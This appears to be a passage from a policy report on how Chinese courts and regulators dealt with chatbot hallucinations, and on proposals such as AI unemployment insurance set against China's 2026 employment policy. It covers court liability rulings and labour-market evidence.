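None of these measures created a standing duty to find and remove hallucinated statements on the public web. In 2026 Li Siyu, of a Communist Party school in Liaoning, was still recommending that data suppliers and developers be required to clean their data and that they build whitelists of approved data. Xu (2026) similarly concluded in *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, a Glasgow thesis, that China and the European Union both treat hallucination as part of general AI risk and that neither has a legal response aimed at it.

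### No published reply

No ministry appears to have published its reply to Liu's data suggestion. That leaves dates and wording as evidence of influence.

The labelling rules and the data standard can't have originated with Liu, given their dates, and the dataset work had also begun before he made his suggestion. The campaign's points on training data and the security ministry's advice on cleaning data came after it and resemble it more closely, but regulators could have found the idea elsewhere. Cleaning data is ordinary practice in machine learning, and Chinese internet regulators were running clean-up campaigns long before chatbots.

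### Who pays for a hallucination

The courts have moved in a different direction from the one Liu proposed. Their leading case is Liang's suit over the nonexistent university campus, on which the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled. The ruling's reasoning on fault matters most for other cases, and Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) set it out in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*.

Liang would have had an easier case if a chatbot counted as a product, because makers of defective products are liable without fault. The court treated it as a service. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose and no workable quality test, that its answers are not normally dangerous in themselves, and that the provider cannot foresee or control each one. Strict liability might also hold back the industry. So Liang had to show that the company had been at fault, and the court measured fault against three duties:

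1. to screen strictly for content that the law forbids;
2. to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a timely alert where major interests are at stake;
3. to use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy.

The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the chat. It also used retrieval, the remedy Zhou Hongyi favours. The court found these measures sufficient. Liang also offered no proof of loss, and the court found the error had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. Neither side appealed.

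Only the third duty concerns accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in a comment on the case that a provider must take reasonable measures but does not have to guarantee the result. Because the court looks to common practice, the standard will rise only when the industry improves.

A case against Baidu ended differently. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found a false claim in Baidu's AI answers that Li had received a three-year prison sentence, next to a photograph of Li in a lawyer's robe. Li complained repeatedly, but the claim never fully disappeared. Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable and that a provider of neutral technology should not be held responsible for them. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that the courts rejected this argument and found Baidu at fault for damaging Li's reputation. Baidu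 had to apologise in writing. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, among other things, but got no money. The judges took into account the early state of the technology and Baidu's later corrections.

Two differences help explain the results. Liang complained of a financial loss, and Chinese law protects people less readily against that than against harm to their reputation. Workers' Daily also reported that the Nanjing court saw Baidu as the producer and publisher of a public answer, with a heavier duty to check it than the Hangzhou court had placed on a chatbot's developer.

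Courts have been stricter with people who publish what a chatbot tells them. A person named in reports only as Xiao Li had to pay 30,000 yuan for posting an AI-written article that invented a corporate link between two companies. In a case the Beijing Internet Court described in March 2026, a defendant asked an AI tool for a video script about a dead livestreamer and used it without checking it. The script accused the streamer's agency of pushing a sick performer to work. The defendant pointed out that the tool had drawn on published articles, but the court still ordered an apology and compensation. These rulings apply to publication, the second step of Liu's loop.

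On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance, the Opinions on AI disputes. Its 24 articles create no new law, Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, but they carry great weight with judges. Liability for harm caused by AI now generally requires fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Sun Haoliang (2026) notes in *规则转译* that self-driving cars and other physical products stay under product liability.

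The Opinions apply internet law's notice rule to chatbots. If a model's output violates someone's personal rights, such as reputation or privacy, the victim notifies the provider, which is liable if it fails to act promptly. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, told state television that providers could not predict every prompt or review so many answers in advance. *技术不是“免责牌”* (Jiang Peishan, 2026) reports that the court's adjudication committee said judges could hold a company liable without notice if the violation was too obvious to miss, though the Opinions have no separate article on this.

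This is much closer to Zhou Hongyi's position than to Liu's. The drafters relied on the "safe harbour" principle that Zhou had asked regulators to borrow eighteen months earlier. In March 2026 the court's president had told the NPC that judges were respecting a "margin for error" in innovation, as Dang (2026) reported in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*. The resemblance doesn't prove that Zhou persuaded anyone, because the principle was already in the Civil Code. Zhou also wanted protection from regulators who might shut a service down, but the Opinions limit only what private claimants can win, and the CAC keeps its powers.

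The notice rule also leaves out most of what worried Liu. It applies only when a victim knows about the falsehood and has a right to complain, but an invented campus or an imaginary battle may mislead thousands of readers without defaming any of them. When a victim does complain, the provider has to stop its own model from repeating the claim, but copies on other websites remain available to other chatbots.

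## Job losses: Liu's proposal, the alternatives and the policy of 2026

Liu's jobs proposal combined insurance for people who lose work to AI with measures to help them avoid or recover from the loss. Sun reports five main parts:

- a pilot of AI unemployment insurance, which the government would lead and companies would operate commercially;
- a dedicated fund to protect the jobs most vulnerable to AI, with encouragement for insurers to develop policies of their own;
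- an early-warning system for unemployment in big manufacturing regions, such as the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta in Guangdong;
- social-responsibility reports in which large users of AI would disclose displaced jobs and re-employment plans;
- more training in AI skills, with free places for people on low incomes.

Sun doesn't say who would pay the premiums, what would trigger a payment or how much a worker would get. It's also unclear whether the fund would pay employers to keep jobs or support workers after they lose them.

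### What ordinary unemployment insurance covers

China already has compulsory unemployment insurance, which employers and employees finance through contributions based on wages. Under the Social Insurance Law, people can claim if they have at least a year of contributions, lost their job against their will, and have registered as unemployed and are looking for work. The maximum duration depends on how long they and their employer paid in:

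| Contributions | Longest benefit period |
|---|---|
| 1 year to under 5 years | 12 months |
| 5 years to under 10 years | 18 months |
| 10 years or more | 24 months |

Provincial governments set the unemployment benefit, which under the 1999 unemployment insurance regulations must be above the local subsistence allowance and below the local minimum wage. A translator who had earned three times the minimum wage would therefore lose more than two-thirds of that income.

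Claims under the ordinary scheme do not depend on why the job disappeared, so a clerk replaced by a chatbot has the same claim as one laid off for lack of orders. A special scheme would be worth having only if it paid more, paid for longer, financed retraining or reached people the ordinary scheme leaves out. Those people include many couriers and drivers, who have no employer paying contributions for them, and graduates who have never had a job.

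The government has good reason to lead such a scheme. People who already expected to lose their jobs would be the most likely to buy private cover, which would push up premiums. Job losses would also come in clusters, since one new AI product can affect a whole occupation at once. Compulsory membership would deal with the first problem, and public money could help with the second.

### Proving that AI took the job

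If AI unemployment insurance pays more than the ordinary kind, somebody has to decide which job losses count as caused by AI. Suppose 100 people answer calls for a company. In a bad year the number of calls falls by 20%, and the company installs a chatbot that handles 40% of the remaining calls. It now needs 48 people and dismisses 52.

Without the chatbot, the company would have dismissed 20 people instead of 52, so AI accounts for 32 of the losses. But the chatbot alone would have displaced 40 people even without the downturn, which puts AI's share at 40. Both counts are defensible, and neither shows which of the 52 people should receive the special benefit.

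An employer's explanation would not be enough to establish whether AI caused a lay-off. If the insurance reduced the cost of lay-offs, firms would have a reason to blame AI for ordinary cuts. However, Chinese labour law gives them a reason to attribute AI-related cuts to other causes. Chen Bing and Ni Lebing (2026), in *AI技术过度应用如何冲击就业*, describe two cases in which employers cited automation and lost.

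In the first, a financial technology company in Hangzhou said AI could do the quality checks assigned to an employee named Zhou. It tried to move Zhou to a lower-paid post and ended the contract when Zhou refused. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded more than 260,000 yuan (about $37,000). In the second, a Beijing technology company automated its collection of map data and abolished the department that had done it by hand. The company argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally, which is a recognised ground for ending a contract, but the dismissal was also ruled unlawful.

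An employer that certified a job as lost to AI might therefore give the worker evidence for a lawsuit. The company reports that Liu wanted would have the same weakness. They would also miss firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, because those firms have no displaced workers to count.

A scheme could cover everyone who loses a job in certain occupations exposed to AI, without requiring each worker to prove that AI was the cause. Some of the money would go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but claims would be quick and workers would not depend on their former employer's account of why the job ended. Someone would still have to update the list of occupations as the technology changed.

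### Charging the firms or protecting everyone

*Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* describes a more detailed scheme that Ma Yide, an NPC deputy and dean of an intellectual property law school in Beijing, proposed in March 2026. Companies planning to replace people with AI on a large scale would assess the effects beforehand and monitor them afterwards, much as developers assess a project's environmental impact. If a project destroyed more jobs than it created, the company would have to put money into retraining those affected and finding them work.

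Ma also wanted changes to ordinary unemployment insurance. The labour ministry would define "technology-driven unemployment", and workers who met the definition would get longer benefits, larger training subsidies and a living allowance while they trained. Ma suggested higher social insurance contributions from firms whose use of AI passed a certain scale, or a separate fund that firms gaining from AI would pay into.

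This gives a clearer answer than Liu's proposal on who should pay. Assessing a project is also easier than working out why each of its former workers lost their job, although the forecast would come from a company that wants to go ahead. A charge based on the scale of AI use needs no proof of individual job losses, but it would also apply to a company that used AI to expand and hire. For the longer benefits, Ma's scheme has the same problem as Liu's of proving that AI caused a job loss.

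Yao Jinbo, chief executive of the listings company 58.com, suggested that the labour ministry run a monitoring system with universities, research institutions and recruitment platforms. That would give companies like Yao's a role, but it would also help fill a gap in Liu's plan, because job adverts can show a fall in hiring that reports on dismissals would miss.

In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, the economist Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favours broader protection. Cai recommends a better social welfare system and reform of household registration, which ties many public services to the place where a person is registered. Registration reform matters in the deltas that Liu named because many factory workers there are migrants from other provinces. Protecting everyone removes the need to decide whether AI caused a particular job loss. But it costs more,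 and unless the tax system changes, the firms that save on wages don't pay an extra share of that cost.

Cai also argues in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that cutting labour is only one way to raise productivity, and that law and policy should push developers towards uses of AI that create work. Cai warns that the new jobs may be fewer than the old ones and arrive later.

Many participants in the 2025 Two Sessions were more hopeful. 田 and 时 (2025) reported the view that cars had put rickshaw pullers out of work but later supported many more jobs. Min Weidong, a deputy from Nanchang University, wanted new businesses that combined AI with manufacturing, online retail, elderly care and remote medicine. The government had a strong reason to prefer plans that created work, because it had promised more than 12 million new urban jobs that year and 12.22 million students were about to graduate. But new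 jobs in the car industry were little help to a rickshaw puller who could not get one, and Liu's insurance was meant for people in that position.

### AI and Chinese jobs so far

The research gives some support to both sides. Yu Linhui (余林徽) and colleagues compared occupations using a large set of company recruitment data. Firms that used more AI wanted fewer people for routine work but more for non-routine work, especially in management and technology. They also advertised new kinds of jobs and paid higher average wages. A journal accepted the study in January 2024, so its data predate today's AI agents, which can do much of the non-routine office work for which demand was then rising.

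Newer hiring figures are less reassuring for beginners. Chen and Ni cite the recruitment site Zhilian, which found that adverts for jobs related to AI agents rose by 455% in the three weeks after the 2026 Spring Festival compared with a year earlier. Demand for some junior white-collar workers kept shrinking. Without the number of jobs, the 455% rise can't show that the new posts made up for the lost ones. Ma described a similar change inside firms, where senior experts work with AI instead of junior assistants.

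A company may also replace people before the software is ready. Chen and Ni mention Klarna, a Swedish payments company that introduced a chatbot in 2024. The chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which Klarna equated with the work of 700 people. In 2025 the chief executive admitted that service had suffered, and Klarna began hiring human agents again. The case is a warning about hasty automation, but it is weak evidence of what the much better systems of late 2026 could do in the same job.

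In their 2026 research review, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi concluded that the results depend on whether firms actually adopt AI, which tasks it replaces or improves, and how firms reorganise the work. They called for better measurement of adoption and more study of young people in entry-level jobs. In *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析* (2025), Lu Yan and Gui Lincui found a risk of wider income gaps and greater difficulty for vulnerable groups.

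None of this research gives a reliable count of people in China who have lost their jobs to AI, which strengthens the case for the monitoring part of Liu's proposal. The insurance part fits the evidence less well, because the clearest signs of trouble concern beginners, and graduates who can't find a first job have no job to insure.

### From the October 2025 plenum to the employment Opinions

In *关于发展数字经济稳定并扩大就业的指导意见* (2018), seven years before Liu's suggestion, the state planning agency and other bodies named AI among the technologies changing employment. They were mainly concerned with a shortage of digital skills and with rules that no longer fitted new kinds of work.

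Policy on AI and jobs then moved quickly between October 2025 and October 2026:

- **October 2025:** A plenum, or full meeting, of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects employment.
- **January 2026:** The labour ministry announced that it would issue a document on AI and jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).
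- **March 2026:** The government work report promised measures to promote employment and new businesses as AI developed. It also called for an "employment-friendly" model of development, as Chen Jianlu (2026) explains in *以就业友好型发展夯实高质量就业根基*.
- **June 2026:** The State Council, China's cabinet, issued an employment plan for 2026–2030. Among its nine groups of tasks were adapting to AI and strengthening early warning, officials told Xinhua. The plan's text makes the avoidance of large-scale unemployment a minimum requirement.
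- **October 2026:** The State Council's General Office issued the employment Opinions, which it signed on the 16th and announced on the 23rd.

Liu made the proposal seven months before the plenum, so it could have influenced later policy. The timing doesn't prove that it did, because the party and the ministries had other sources of advice and years of earlier work on digital employment. The phrase "employment-friendly" isn't evidence of influence either, because it doesn't appear in Sun's account of the proposal.

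### How the Opinions compare with Liu's proposal

Xinhua summarised the Opinions as 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs, upgrading industries in ways that preserve work, training, employment services, workers' rights and social security, and risk monitoring. The full text confirms that the government did not adopt AI unemployment insurance.

| Liu's proposal, 2025 | Nearest measure in the Opinions, 2026 | Uptake |
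|---|---|---|
| Pilot of AI unemployment insurance | Ordinary benefits, on time and in full, for insured workers who qualify | None |
| Fund for the most exposed jobs, and commercial policies | Job guidance, training and start-up support for eligible workers affected by AI | None for the fund or the policies |
| Early warning in manufacturing regions | Shared data and monitoring models for regions and industries | Substantial, but without naming the two deltas |
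| Company reports on displaced jobs and re-employment plans | Encouragement for firms to warn affected workers and help them change jobs; risk assessment of some projects | Partial |
| Free AI training for people on low incomes | Training for young people, migrant workers and the unemployed, and more public online courses | Partial |

The Opinions come closest to Liu's proposal on monitoring. Government departments are to share data on AI industries and employment, carry out special surveys, and add job losses from AI to their existing plans against mass unemployment. Liu had asked for a warning system in particular manufacturing regions, while the Opinions cover every industry nationwide. The broader coverage is an advantage if office workers are the first to lose their jobs.

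The General Office was more cautious about what companies must do. It encourages them to try a "buffer period", in which they tell affected workers in advance about a large AI rollout and help them move to other work. Advance notice may be more useful to an employee than an annual report, but it gives the public no figures, and companies can decline to provide it.

The Opinions require reviewers to assess the risk to jobs as part of the approval process for AI projects that need official approval to enter a market and could seriously affect employment. Other projects are assessed where circumstances allow. These rules resemble Ma's proposal more than Liu's, although the plenum had asked for better assessments five months before Ma spoke. The Opinions impose no charge on companies that gain from AI and don't define a serious effect on employment.

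The General Office also told officials to favour AI in dangerous jobs and in those short of workers, and to control the scope and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. Liu's proposal, as Sun reports it, included no such controls. If officials apply the General Office's controls strictly, they could protect more jobs than an insurance scheme would, but with some loss of productivity. The document has no deadlines, thresholds or budget of its own, so its effect will depend heavily on local governments.

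For gig workers, the General Office wants wider basic pension coverage and more trials of work injury insurance, but it does not extend unemployment insurance to them. A driver who loses income to autonomous taxis could therefore have a better pension but no unemployment benefit to claim.

Calls for more specific measures have continued since the Opinions came out. *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), by a professor at Renmin University, argues for better special unemployment protection and for trials of income support while workers change occupations. According to Chen and Ni, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, spoke on 3 November of universal social protection that provides a minimum for everyone. That is closer to Cai's approach than to separate insurance for job losses caused by AI.

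### Liu's forecast of October 2026

By then Liu expected far more disruption than an insurance pilot could handle. In the interview with 李 on 22 October 2026, the day before the government announced the Opinions, Liu estimated that 10–20% of people might be able to produce everything society now needs. Liu said this could happen in five years, or ten at most. Liu's response combined a social safety net, which had been Liu's first suggestion of 2026, with shorter working hours and new kinds of paid activity. People might one day be paid for exercising every day or for singing well.

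Insurance that workers pay for could not carry a change of that size. Suppose that everyone in work earns the same wage and that people without work receive 40% of it. If *u* is the share of people without work, the contribution each worker must pay, as a share of the wage, is:

0.4 × *u* / (1 − *u*)

If 5% of workers are unemployed, the contribution is about 2% of wages. It rises to 10% of wages at 20% unemployment and to an impossible 160% at 80% unemployment. In Liu's forecast the goods would still be produced, so society could support people without jobs, but the money would have to come from company profits or general taxes. Raising it that way is a much larger political question than starting an insurance pilot, and the interview contains no answer to it.

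Liu's idea of sharing the work fits the numbers better. A week of three four-hour days is 12 hours, or 30% of the usual 40. If a fifth of the present labour were enough, everyone could work eight hours a week, so Liu's 12 would leave some time for new services. But the remaining jobs may need skills that most people lack. A hospital can't share a surgeon's work among people without surgical training.

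Liu's forecast goes well beyond the Chinese evidence. Falling demand for junior office workers could be an early stage of what he describes, or it could be part of a much smaller change in which firms need fewer beginners but keep most other staff. Liu gave no calculation in the interview, and as the head of an AI company he has a commercial reason to expect a lot from the technology. But AI has improved so quickly that studies of earlier systems are a poor guide to the next ten years.

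Liu and more optimistic economists disagree mainly about speed. Zhang Jie of Renmin University told Beijing Daily, in *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), that AI's main strength, unlike the internet's, is replacing people rather than connecting them. Zhang still thought the risks manageable if change came gradually, because workers could learn new skills and move to service industries such as tourism. On Liu's timetable, AI might have reached a worker's new occupation by the end of two years of retraining.
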